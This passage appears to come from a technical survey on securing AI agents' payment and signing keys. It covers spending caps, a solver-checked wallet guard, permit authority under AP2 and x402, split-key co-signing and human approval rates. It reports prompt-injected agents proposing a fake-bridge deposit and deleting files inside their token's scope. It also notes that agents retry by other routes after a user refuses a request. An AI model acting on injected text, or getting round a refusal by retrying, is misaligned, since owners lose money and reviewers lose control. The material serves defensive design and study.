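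Expiry also limits n if renewal needs something the attacker doesn't control. If the agent's software renews the key automatically every evening, expiry stops a thief with an old copy but not an attacker who is still steering the agent. If the company runs k agents and each has its own cap, the bound becomes k × c × n, because one poisoned web page can reach all of them.

The formula also assumes that each signature transfers only the stated amount, and does so before revocation. Token permits can break these assumptions. It works only for losses that add up across signatures. Sambrook and Sovio's kernel sensibly limits each session to 15 signatures, but a single signature on a bad contract or a malicious software release may do all the damage the attacker wants.

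### A solver that checks the losses

The wallet in *Proof-Gated Signing* combines limits at the signer with limits in a contract. A guard program holds the signing key, and the agent can only propose transactions to it. The guard also works out the conditions, described in the previous section, that the contract enforces when a transaction runs.

The guard first runs the proposal on a copy of the blockchain and records how the wallet's balances change. It rejects the proposal if money would go to an ordinary account that isn't on the list of payees, if a payee would receive more than its cap, or if an untrusted contract would keep permission to spend the wallet's tokens. It also rejects the proposal if a contract that the wallet owns would get a new owner, or if tokens without a known price would move.

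It then compares what leaves the wallet with what comes back. In the tests, the rule was

L ≤ 0.03 × V + $25

where V is the value that leaves the wallet and L is the part that doesn't return, both excluding payments to approved payees. The losses in one session must also stay below $5,000 in total. Since market prices are uncertain, the rule has to hold for every price within 0.5% of a reference price.

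The guard checks this with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. Here, the solver searches for prices within the range that would break the rule. If it finds any, the guard rejects the proposal and shows those prices to the agent. If it proves there are none, the proposal passes.

Suppose the agent swaps $10,000 of a dollar-backed token for ether worth $9,800 at reference prices. In the worst case, the token is worth 0.5% more and the ether 0.5% less, so the loss is $10,050 − $9,751 = $299. The rule allows a loss of up to 0.03 × $10,050 + $25 = $326.50, so the swap passes. A deposit of $10,000 into a fake bridge returns nothing, so it fails.

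The prices may also change before the transaction runs, so the guard repeats the search over every outcome that the wallet's contract would accept. It first tries allowing the incoming ether to fall 1% short of the simulated amount. In this example, the loss could then reach about $397, which is too much. The guard therefore removes the leeway, and the contract will cancel the swap unless at least the simulated amount arrives. Simpler code could do the same job for this policy, as the paper acknowledges, but the solver is there for more complicated policies.

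Without a defence, the 140 attacks in the test took $12.18 million in simulated funds. With the guard, they took about $42,000, all through swaps that each lost about 1.8%, a loss the rule allows. The session budget stopped each of those attacks once it had taken between $4,530 and $4,760. By the formula above, an attacker who repeated this over ten sessions could take almost $50,000. A fixed list of permitted contracts and recipients, the most common kind of wallet policy, stopped 71.4% of attacks and wrongly blocked 16.7% of harmless transactions, compared with 2.5% for the guard.

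One group of attacks used a token whose owner can charge a fee on each transfer. The attacker set the fee to zero while the guard checked the payment, then raised the fee. The wallet sent the right amount, but the payee received only 10% to 70% of it. A limit on what leaves the wallet can't catch this. The full system caught it because its contract also checks what the payee receives. A version without that check let all ten payments through. An audit of the paper's first draft had found a related mistake, in which the guard credited the amount sent rather than the amount that arrived.

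Tight budgets also block legitimate transactions. The guard counts fees and unfavourable prices as losses, so ordinary trading uses up the $5,000 too. In five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, 183 of 200 passed. The guard refused nine because of the budget, in three of the sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. When the simulated market's prices drifted away from the guard's reference prices, only 155 passed. A smaller c reduces the worst-case loss but makes the agent stop more often, and a company that keeps raising the budget to get its work done also raises its worst-case loss.

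In the paper's 20 live-agent episodes, described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku each proposed the fake-bridge deposit. The guard blocked it both times, as did the fixed list of permitted contracts. The guard also rejected two faulty proposals from Haiku, which would have failed anyway, and approved the other proposals in tasks without an attack. The live episodes therefore show the guard blocking only one kind of attack, twice, and most of the evidence for it comes from the scripted tests.

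The guard refuses fake bridges because they take money from the wallet without returning anything at once. A genuine bridge does the same, so the guard would refuse it too. An owner who uses bridges has to list the ones she trusts, and her protection against fake ones then depends on that list being correct.

Payments to listed payees don't count towards the $5,000 budget either. They have separate caps, which the tests set at $20,000 for one payee and $10,000 for another. The budget therefore doesn't protect the owner if one of those payees plants the injected text.

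### What a valid token still permits

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measures what an attacker can do within the limits. The October 2026 version, which withdraws several claims of the first, reports 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a sandbox with real files. The agents could delete files only through a gate outside the model, which required a token stating the folder the agent could delete from and compared it with the requested path. The tokens and signed records used HMAC, where the same secret is used to create and check them, so they aren't strictly digital signatures, but the question about scope is the same.

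No trial removed a file outside the token's scope. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in 750 of the trials ordinary code rejected a forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record before any model ran. In the other trials, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the gate blocked every attempt.

In 34 of those attempts, the path went through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) inside the permitted folder to a target outside it. A gate that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. Leong's gate followed the link before deciding. The effectiveness of a limit on a path or name depends on checking what it leads to, because the attacker often chooses the name.

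The more important result came from 42 trials in which the attacker asked for something the token did allow. A validly signed record contained an instruction to delete files in the permitted folder, and the agent's runtime held a valid token for that folder. In 31 of the 42 trials (74%), files in the folder were gone afterwards. The limit on answer length had cut off some of Claude Sonnet 5's requests, and when Leong raised it and reran the test, the number rose to 36. The trials reused a small set of prompts, and nobody has independently replicated them, so the 74% rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. They do show that the gate could not distinguish an attacker's instruction from one the owner wanted.

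This qualifies the claim in *Delegation Without Trust* that its broker blocks confused deputies. The broker checks that a token is genuine and unrevoked, that the right program is using it, and that the requested action is within the token's restrictions. A redirected sub-agent passes all these checks if the attacker wants an action that the sub-agent's task permits (1.5 actions on average).

Leong's token could have covered only a single file. But then someone would have to know which file before the agent starts, as with a content commitment. A payment key that allows 2,000 euros a day to known suppliers blocks payments to a stranger's account, but a known supplier who hides an instruction in his own invoice can still collect 2,000 euros a day that the company doesn't owe him.

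## What a signed payment lets its holder do

A spending limit protects the principal only if the object the agent signs stays within it. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where every part of the limit appears correctly in the signed object and the limit still fails. A person asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte by Friday, for at most 25 USDC, a dollar-pegged token, on the Base network. The agent asks her wallet to sign a permit that lists the shop's address, exactly 25 USDC, the USDC contract on Base and a Friday deadline. If the wallet displays these fields, they match what she approved.

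The standard for permits, which Lundfall (2020) wrote as *ERC-2612*, works in three steps.

1. Anyone holding the signed permit submits it to the token's contract, no later than the deadline.
2. The contract checks the signature and a counter that prevents reuse. It then records an allowance of 25 USDC for the spender, here the shop.
3. The spender tells the contract to move up to that amount, and chooses the recipient.

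The contract checks the deadline only when someone submits the permit. After that, the allowance stays open until the spender uses it up or the owner changes it. The shop, or a thief who steals the shop's key next month, can send the 25 USDC to any address.

If Bean & Byte submits the permit and collects its money immediately, the allowance drops to zero and a later thief gets nothing. The risk comes from permits the shop hasn't used, perhaps because the order failed or the buyer paid another way.

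The displayed fields don't show how long an allowance lasts, because that depends on the token's code. Lundfall mentions a token called Stake whose permit function takes the same inputs as the Dai token's, but whose approvals expire. In the draft standard *ERC-8255*, Salem (2026) proposes that all of a token's approvals expire after a maximum period, which is 24 hours in the sample code. The permit's deadline would still limit only when it can be submitted, and Salem asks wallets to show that deadline and the approval's expiry separately. Under the sample code, someone could submit the coffee permit late on Friday and the spender could use the allowance on Saturday, still choosing the recipient.

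### AP2 and x402

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one of two protocols that shape much of the current work on agent payments. Google introduced it with the support of more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 uses *mandates*, signed statements of what a principal allows an agent to buy or pay. At launch these were the intent, cart and payment mandates, and some papers still use those names. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types, a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, each with an open and a closed form.

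A closed Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a closed Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Both contain a hash of the checkout that the merchant signed, so nobody can swap the basket afterwards.

If the buyer is present, she sees the final checkout and approves both closed mandates on a trusted surface, an interface that must run without a language model. If she will be absent, she approves open mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and constraints such as allowed merchants, a price range and an expiry time. The agent later fills in the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then use ordinary code to check that the closed mandates fit the constraints.

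x402 takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". A payment runs as follows.

1. The agent requests a page or service.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, including the network, the token, the amount and the address to pay.
3. The wallet signs a payment on those terms, and the agent repeats its request with the payment attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a service that handles payments for merchants, to verify the payment and later to settle it on the blockchain.

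Coinbase created x402 and gave it to the Linux Foundation. In July, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new x402 Foundation, whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard and Google, had begun running it. x402's *Exact* describes a scheme in which the buyer signs for the advertised price. Under the "upto" scheme, the buyer signs for a maximum and the seller charges for actual use.

An AP2 mandate and an x402 payment describe the same purchase in different terms. AP2's *Payment Mandate* identifies the payee by an ID, a name and an optional website, and gives the amount in cents. To make an x402 payment, a wallet needs a blockchain address, a token contract and an amount in the token's smallest unit, which for USDC is a millionth of a token. An amount of 1000 therefore means 10 dollars in a Payment Mandate, but a tenth of a cent in the USDC example in x402's *Payment Schemes*. The units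 are easy to get wrong. AP2's own documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, then gives 100.50 as an example.

Some trusted component has to translate between the two. In AP2's sample code for paying over x402, You et al. found that the recipient and amount in the signed payment came from the x402 payment requirements, which the seller writes.

### Authority closure

You and colleagues define a mandate in the wallet's terms as

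M = (c, a, Y, κ, [t₀, t₁])

where c is the blockchain, a the token contract, Y a finite set of payee addresses, κ the total cap and [t₀, t₁] the period in which payments may happen. The meaning of the mandate, ⟦M⟧, is the set of all sequences of transfers it allows. In an allowed sequence, every transfer uses token a on chain c, goes to an address in Y and happens between t₀ and t₁, and the amounts satisfy Σvᵢ ≤ κ.

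Let σ now stand for the whole signed object, and let W be everything already in place on the blockchain, such as an approval the owner gave earlier. The *authority closure* Auth_W(σ) is the set of all transfer sequences out of the owner's wallet that an adversary can cause with σ and none of her other signatures. The adversary may control the agent, the merchant, the facilitator and the spender, and may decide when to submit the object, try it repeatedly or split the amount. The signed object *refines* the mandate, written σ ⊑ M, if and only if

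Auth_W(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧

For the coffee order, Y contains only the shop's address and κ is 25 million units. The permit's authority closure includes a payment of 25 USDC to the shop on Thursday, which the mandate allows, and a payment of 25 USDC to a stranger in three weeks, which the mandate forbids. The permit doesn't refine the mandate, because its closure contains at least one forbidden sequence.

A buyer who trusts Bean & Byte with 25 dollars may not care where the shop sends the money. You et al. also test a relaxed definition, under which money that a payee sends elsewhere counts as paid to that payee. The permit still fails, because the shop can take the money after Friday. The strict definition is more appropriate when the merchant's key might be stolen, since the thief would then choose the address.

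### Why three common checks miss it

A wallet can check the payee, amount, token, network and expiry in the object against those in the mandate. The coffee permit passes because the check covers only the signed fields, not what the token's contract will do with them.

An x402 facilitator checks the payment against the merchant's terms. If a dishonest merchant asks for payment to a different address or on a different network than the buyer approved, the signed payment still matches those terms and passes. The facilitator never receives the mandate, so it can't detect the mismatch.

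A wallet can also simulate the transaction before signing. Simulation tests one sequence from the authority closure, usually the intended one. Submitting the permit changes no balance, so the simulation shows nothing leaving the wallet. In the code-replacement attacks on trading pools, simulation failed because the contract changed after the check. A permit can defeat simulation even if no contract changes, because the holder can use it in a sequence that wasn't simulated.

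### Which signed objects can respect a mandate

For a mandate with a finite list of payees, a cap and an end date, You and colleagues prove that a signed object can refine it only under three conditions. Signed fields or trusted contract code must fix the recipients, the signed fields must limit the total amount, and transfers must be possible only within the mandate's period. If any of these is missing, the adversary can pick another recipient, take more than the cap or make a transfer after the mandate has expired.

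Ethereum's *ERC-3009* lets a token's owner authorize a transfer by signing the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest times the transfer can happen, and a number that prevents reuse. When someone submits the authorization, the token contract checks that the current time is between those two times. The submitter can't change the recipient. x402 uses this method by default for tokens that support it, such as USDC.

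For other tokens, x402 can use Permit2, a shared contract from the exchange Uniswap. The owner gives Permit2 a standing approval once, and it moves her tokens only when she signs a further message. In the basic version, the spender chooses the recipient when making the transfer. x402 adds the shop's address to the signed data as a *witness* and names its own settlement contract as the spender. That contract pays the address in the witness. A different spender contract could accept the same witness and pay someone else, so the wallet's check before signing has to cover the spender's code as well as the witness.

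An ERC-7710 delegation lets another party, the delegate, make the owner's account carry out calls, within restrictions called caveats. Like the restrictions in a macaroon, each caveat can only reduce the authority. But a caveat that fixes the recipient's address doesn't control where the tokens end up if the delegate can still call the token's approve function, because the fixed address then gets an allowance that it can spend anywhere.

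| Signed object | Who chooses the recipient | When it can move money | Can it respect such a mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token approval or ERC-2612 permit | The spender | Until the owner revokes it | No |
| Permit2 allowance | The spender | Until it expires | Only under the relaxed definition, with a payee as spender |
| Permit2 signature transfer without a witness | The spender | Once, before its deadline | Only under the relaxed definition, with a payee as spender |
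| ERC-3009 authorization | The owner | Once, within the signed period | Yes |
| x402 payment through Permit2 | The owner | Once, within the signed period | Yes |
| ERC-7710 delegation | The delegate, unless a caveat fixes it | Until a caveat ends it | Yes, if caveats fix recipient, amount and time |
| Ordinary transfer sent by the wallet | The owner | At once, by assumption | Yes |
| Signed transfer that the agent keeps | The owner | Until the transaction's number is used | No |

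"Yes" means the object is safe if its fields have the right values, so a wallet still has to check them. Approvals and permits that make Permit2 the spender are an exception to the "No" in the top row. Under x402, a wallet can be asked to sign an unlimited approval for Permit2 so that the facilitator can pay the network fees. Nobody can use this approval to move money without another signature from the owner, provided Permit2's code works as written, even though it looks far more dangerous than a permit for 25 USDC.

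### Computing the authority before signing

You and colleagues built a wallet-side checker called Closure, about 230 lines of Python. For each object it works out a footprint, which covers the chain c′, the token a′, the possible recipients R, the maximum total A and the period [f, l] in which transfers can happen. It accepts the object if

c′ = c, a′ = a, R ⊆ Y, A ≤ κ and [f, l] ⊆ [t₀, t₁]

Closure also accepts objects that give no power over tokens by themselves, such as the approval for Permit2. The coffee permit is capped at 25 USDC, but it allows payment to any address and never expires. Closure refuses it and gives the recipient and the time as the reasons, which an agent could use to request a permit that fixes both.

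For a delegation, the checker starts from unlimited authority and reduces it for each caveat it recognises. A daily allowance of p under a seven-day mandate counts as 7p, although a wallet might display only "p per day". Closure ignores caveats it doesn't recognise, since caveats can only reduce authority. It keeps a list of contracts with trusted code and assumes the worst about any other, so an outdated list makes it refuse legitimate payments but not accept bad ones.

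### The test on 2,130 signed objects

The team generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 types that a wallet may have to sign. Some were correct translations of a mandate, including cases exactly on its limits. Others contained mistakes or manipulations, such as a payee address with the same first and last four characters as the right one, cents read as dollars, or a deadline after the mandate's end.

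The researchers tested what each object allowed by running 62,979 attack programs against copies of the contracts on a local blockchain. Each program could submit the object, spend an allowance or let time pass, in up to eight steps. An object counted as violating if any program caused a transfer that the mandate forbade. Of the 2,130 objects, 1,680 were violating and 450 were not.

| Check | Violating objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
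|---|---|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulate, and refuse leftover allowances | 630 |
| Match the displayed fields | 570 |
| Match the fields and the expiry date | 295 |
| Address list, with amount, token and network checks | 646 |
| Match fields and expiry, for suitable object types only | 175 |
| Closure | 0 |

Closure also accepted all 450 harmless objects, while the address list wrongly refused 108 of them. The x402 facilitator's check applied to 780 of the violating objects. It accepted 120 of these when the terms came from the mandate and 690 when the merchant wrote the terms.

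The paper's main finding is that 265 violating objects passed both the field-and-expiry check and the address list. Of these, 90 resembled the coffee permit and displayed the right payee, amount, token, network and expiry date. Another 90 became valid before the mandate began, and 55 allowed a total that exceeded the cap by a few of the token's smallest units. The last 30 were pairs of authorizations for one payment, which let the shop collect twice. An agent can create such a pair by retrying. The first 90 and the 30 pairs are more worrying than the rest, so 265 overstates how many would cause a serious loss.

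In one of the permit cases, the buyer's limit was 285.09 USDC and her mandate ended after 46.4 hours. The permit passed simulation, the field-and-expiry check and the address list. An attack program submitted it immediately, waited, and moved the full amount to the adversary's address 30 days after the mandate expired.

The loss can also differ greatly from the amount shown. Suppose the software assumes USDC has 18 decimal places instead of 6, which makes the amount 10¹² times too large. A payment of that exact amount fails because the wallet doesn't have enough money. If the same mistake is in an "upto" maximum or an allowance, the adversary can take the whole balance. When each test wallet held a realistic 2,000 USDC, 90 unlimited allowances cost their owners the full balance, or 180,000 dollars in total.

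Closure was also tested inside x402's own client software, with purchases on a local blockchain. On the Permit2 route, a 25 USDC purchase went through. The client's own limit was 40 USDC, so a new quote for 26 USDC from the same shop reached the wallet, but Closure refused it before signing. It also refused a quote for 25 USDC to another payee. A decision took between 3 and 12 microseconds for the typical object in each family, so the delay is no reason to skip the check.

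### How far to trust the perfect score

You et al. wrote both the checker and the attack programs, so the same oversight could affect both. They acknowledge this and added two tests. First, they ran a standard fuzzing tool, which tries its own sequences of actions, on a sample of 71 objects. It found a forbidden transfer for 49 of the 56 violating objects and for none of the other 15. The seven it missed needed precise timing, a precise amount or a particular order of steps. Second, they weakened the checker's rules in 22 ways, one at a time, and compared its output with the attack results. This exposed 21 of the changes, and the remaining one made no practical difference.

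The perfect score also came after much debugging. Whenever the checker and the attack programs gave conflicting results during development, the team compared the execution with the contracts' source code. They always found the fault in the test software and never changed Closure to match it. This is a reasonable way to build a test, and the final agreement is good evidence that Closure's rules describe these particular contracts correctly, but it isn't a blind trial.

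The proof that Closure never accepts a violating object assumes that the trusted contracts behave as their code specifies, that the owner has no other open authorizations apart from approvals for Permit2 and trusted account code, and that an ordinary transfer executes the moment the wallet signs it. On a real network, an ordinary transfer can be delayed and has no expiry date, so the paper advises wallets to avoid ordinary transfers when a mandate has a deadline.

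A generator produced the objects with faults the team chose, so the figures don't show how often real agents or merchants produce bad ones. The team also had to use a substitute for USDC's contract in the main test, though the trial purchases used Circle's real code. They restrict access to the working attack sequences because thieves could adapt them, which makes the results harder to reproduce independently.

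### An honest agent can sign too much

The coffee permit can go wrong even if the agent has read only honest text and tried to do exactly what the buyer asked. In that case, neither better resistance to prompt injection nor keeping the key in secure hardware would help. A content commitment might not help either. If the buyer's own software had chosen the permit and stored its hash in advance, the signer would find a match and sign. The hash confirms which bytes the buyer chose, but doesn't show what a contract will let other people do with them.

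In the invoice attack, the attacker needs to reach the agent before it signs, but he can exploit a signed permit by breaking into the shop that holds it a month later, after the buyer has switched off the agent.

You et al. suggest that wallets display this authority in words. For the coffee permit, they propose "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever". This is slightly too strong, because only the spender can use the allowance, though anyone can submit the permit, and the owner can revoke it. It would still warn the owner much better than a deadline of Friday. They also want payment mandates to include the payee's addresses, the token contract, an exact expiry time and a hash of the object that the wallet signs.

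Closure depends only on the object, not on why the agent wants it signed, so it also limits injected requests. If a hostile page leads the agent to pay a thief's address, the payment fails the recipient check. But an attacker who only wants to influence which product the agent buys from an approved shop can stay within the mandate.

Closure assumes that the wallet already holds a correct translation of the mandate, with the merchant's name matched to the right address. Under AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate's contents before the buyer sees them on the trusted surface. A redirected agent could enter the wrong merchant in the draft, and if the buyer approves it, Closure will enforce the attacker's version.

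## Requiring a human to approve or co-sign

*Human co-signing* is a rule that a signer issues a signature, or a recipient accepts one, only if a person has approved the content being signed. The buyer's protection against a wrong mandate depends on what she notices before she approves it. Sambrook and Sovio's kernel relies on a person in the same way whenever no hash is on file.

### Approving, co-signing and setting limits

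The simplest design puts a prompt in front of a complete key. The finance director sees each request, and when she clicks "approve", a program passes it to the signer. The key can still sign without her, so anyone who reaches it by another route bypasses the prompt, just as the developer's automatic git signing bypassed the checking program.

A split key removes that route. The agent's side holds one share, a device in her pocket holds the other, and both are needed to sign. A multi-signature wallet has a similar effect but uses several complete keys. The contract holding the money releases it only after enough key holders have signed.

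She can also approve limits in advance and let the agent sign within them, as AP2's open mandates allow. She makes one decision, when she chooses and with time to read the terms, but she never sees the individual purchases. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. For example, a finance director who allowed daily payments to a supplier in March may not want the agent to make them in June, after a dispute over a delivery.

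### Splitting a Schnorr signature

Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin and many other systems accept, are easy to split between two signers because the calculation only adds and multiplies the secret key. Let G be a public element of a group in which anyone can compute xG from a number x, but nobody can feasibly recover x from xG. All numbers are remainders modulo the group's size, a large prime. The agent's side holds one share of the secret key, a, and the director's device holds the other, b. The bank knows the public key P = (a + b)G. They sign a message m as follows.

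1. Each side picks a fresh random number, u for the agent's side and v for the device. They exchange uG and vG, and both compute R = uG + vG.
2. Both compute e = H(R, P, m), where H is a hash.
3. The agent's side computes s₁ = u + e·a, and the device computes s₂ = v + e·b.
4. The signature is R together with s = s₁ + s₂.

The bank accepts it if sG = R + eP, which holds because

sG = (u + v)G + e(a + b)G = R + eP

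The random v hides b inside s₂, so the agent's side never learns b. The device must use each v only once, because two answers with the same v would let the agent's side solve for b. Practical protocols also make each side commit to its random value before seeing the other's. Otherwise a cheating side could use many simultaneous sessions to forge a signature.

Nobody can complete a signature on m without s₂, and s₂ works only for this m because e is computed from m. But if the device answers every request automatically, a redirected agent can send the order for 9,000 euros, get s₂ back, and produce a signature as valid as if one program had held the whole key. The agent and the device together are then the signing oracle. The split still protects against theft of one share, but it protects against injected text only if someone at the second device reads m and can refuse.

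The device also has to compute e itself. If it accepts e from the agent's computer, it could display "pay the caterer 200 euros" while its answer completes a signature on something else.

### What the person has to see

In 1998 Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that a signed message can't carry a hidden meaning or one that differs from what its signer saw. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) call the opposite *blind signing*, in which a signer approves an opaque signature request without understanding it.

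Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the phrase "what you see is what you sign" is "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one possible representation of them. For example, an employee who opens the poisoned invoice sees an ordinary invoice, but if she signs the file, she also signs the white text. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, add that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because in practice nobody can easily assess the computer's integrity. Their remedy works directly only for plain ASCII text, and anything with more formatting needs a specially defined layout language. A payment order fits that restriction well, but a formatted contract doesn't. A 2,000-line code change is plain text, but it won't be readable on a small screen.

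People may not understand even a readable request. Qin and Duan surveyed 50 cryptocurrency users, three quarters of whom had used wallets for more than a year. When asked to sign, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at the network or the expiry time. In a second study, 30 people looked at simulated wallet screens, decided whether to sign, and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

| Request | Would sign | Average risk rating |
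|---|---|---|
| Vote in a project's governance | 70.0% | 2.00 |
| Ordinary spending permission | 43.3% | 2.93 |
| Suspicious contract | 43.3% | 2.90 |
| Phishing request | 40.0% | 3.10 |
| Unlimited spending permission | 40.0% | 4.33 |
| Transfer through a bridge | 23.3% | 3.38 |

The participants signed the phishing request almost as often as the ordinary permission, a difference of one person in 30. They recognised the unlimited permission as the riskiest request, but 12 of them would have signed it anyway. The screens were simulated and no one could lose money, which may have made people careless. The near-identical signing rates for good and bad requests are still a poor result for anyone who relies on the prompt.

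Qin and Duan then built a tool that translates signing requests into plain language with risk cues. In a test with 128 people, its users identified risky signatures more accurately than users of an ordinary wallet interface and reported a lower workload. Better displays therefore help, but only if they explain what the signed object can do. A correct description of the coffee permit's fields would include the Friday deadline but might not cover everything the permit allows. A participant in the forum thread *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* adds that a contract can carry an accurate description while its underlying code does something else.

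Approval prompts from coding agents often show less than wallet prompts do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production consist of a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

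The finance director also needs something to compare a payment with before she approves it. If she sees "9,000 euros to account X" next to the visible invoice, she may notice that the invoice gives a different account. If the attacker also changed the visible account number, the payment and the invoice will match, and only the company's own records or a call to the supplier can expose the change.

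### The Bybit theft

On or about 21 February 2025, North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in virtual assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit kept the assets in a cold wallet, which is meant to be out of reach of online attackers, and managed the wallet through a web service called Safe{Wallet}. NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* reports that at least three people had to approve each transaction.

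CertiK's *Bybit incident technical analysis* relays the account that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, gave in a livestream about two hours after the theft. The team was making a routine transfer out of the cold wallet, and he was the last to sign. All the signers saw the correct address and transaction data on a page whose web address they had verified as Safe's, but they actually signed a change to the wallet's contract that gave the attacker control of it. Bybit blamed an attack that "masked the signing interface", in a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025).

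Zhou had an interest in presenting his team as careful, and the sources disagree about how the signers were deceived. CertiK calls it phishing by unknown means, NCC Group points to vulnerabilities in the web interface, and an investigation by Safe, cited by Schneier on Security, found no sign of unauthorised access to Safe's infrastructure. They agree that the signers approved one transaction while looking at another. Check Point Research's *The Bybit incident when research meets reality* adds that the thieves didn't exploit any flaw in the wallet's contract, which received the valid signatures it required from the authorised signers.

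Requiring several signers protects against one careless or dishonest person. It protects much less if they all look at the same altered page, because they can all make the same mistake. One signer who decoded the transaction on separate equipment would probably have protected better than two additional signers using the same website.

No AI agent took part in the Bybit theft. But if an attacker controls an agent that prepares transactions on the computer where a person reviews them, the agent could do what the altered web page did.

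### When every message passes through a compromised machine

*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) works out when a person can approve something through a computer that an attacker controls. The model has a human H, a server S, the compromised computer P and possibly a trusted device D. The human can send, receive, compare, join and split messages, and think up random values. She has unlimited memory, but she can't encrypt or sign in her head. The goal is an *authentic channel*, in which the server learns a message m only if the human communicated m.

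If she has no link to a trusted device and shares no secret with the server, they prove that no protocol can provide this. Suppose some protocol did let her convince her bank that she wants to pay the caterer 200 euros. Everything the bank receives from her comes through P, and she knows nothing and can compute nothing that P can't. The attacker can therefore run her whole part of the protocol himself, with "pay 9,000 euros to X" as the message. The bank receives messages that look exactly like an honest customer's, and accepts. Changing the bank's software or the prompt's design can't prevent this.

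A secret can help only with messages written down beforehand. If the bank has posted her a sheet of single-use codes on which 7731 means "pay the caterer 200 euros", she can type 7731 into the compromised computer, and P can't turn it into another instruction without knowing the other codes. For messages she makes up herself, Basin and colleagues prove that she needs the device even if she has memorised secrets.

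The device can be quite simple. One of their examples has a small display and a key k that it shares with the server.

1. She types m into the computer, which passes it to the device.
2. The device displays m and a code c = h(k, m), where h is a hash.
3. She checks that the displayed message is the one she typed, and types c into the computer.
4. The computer sends m and c to the server, which recomputes the code and compares.

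If the computer changes the message at the start, the user sees the wrong message on the device. If it changes the message at the end, the code no longer matches. The computer can still read the payment or refuse to send it, so the user gets authenticity but not secrecy. The protocol works even though the device's only input comes from the compromised computer, because the user reads the device's display directly.

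When an agent prepares a payment, the human approver has no message of her own to compare with the display. She can be sure that the bank will receive what she is reading, but she must still judge whether to pay it. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) argue in *I-HITL* that human approval of an agent's actions requires a trusted device outside the agent's reach. The device must also be able to prove that it generated its own key, and they say common authenticator apps and hardware wallets don't meet these requirements. A phone that can prove this qualifies if the agent can't operate it, but a second window on the agent's computer doesn't.

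### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. On its own, a high approval rate proves little about how carefully users review requests, since most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

In a controlled study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

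Anthropic was testing a product that replaces these prompts, so it had a reason to welcome a low number. The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment with none of their own data at risk, so people guarding their company's bank account might do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Let n be the number of signing requests a person reviews in a day, q the share that an attacker has influenced, and d the probability that she catches a bad one. If she misses the rest, the expected number of bad signatures per day is

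n·q·(1 − d)

Suppose, for illustration, that she reviews 50 requests a day and one in 100 is bad. Over 30 days, 15 bad requests reach her. The table applies the detection rates from Anthropic's study.

| Reviewer | d | Bad signatures in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 15.0 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 14.3 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 13.0 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 12.5 |
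| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 1.7 |

The classifier's rate was measured on dangerous commands that it could recognise from their text. It can't determine where an account number came from, so its advantage would probably be smaller for payments.

Adding a human reviewer to the classifier barely changed the result in this study. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed. The classifier and testers together would have stopped 943 of 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. More reviewers wouldn't help much either. Three average testers judging independently would all miss a given command about 64% of the time (0.864³).

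Other evidence supports this, though most of it concerns file operations and coding rather than signing. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information.

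Many people opt out of approving actions before fatigue sets in. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. The same setting on a signing tool would turn off co-signing without changing anything about the key.

Agents can also ask again. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternative paths after a user denies a request. If a reviewer independently catches each version of a request with probability d, at least one of t attempts passes with probability 1 − dᵗ. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests would let at least one of three attempts through 27% of the time. A signer could limit repeated attempts by locking the session after a refusal.

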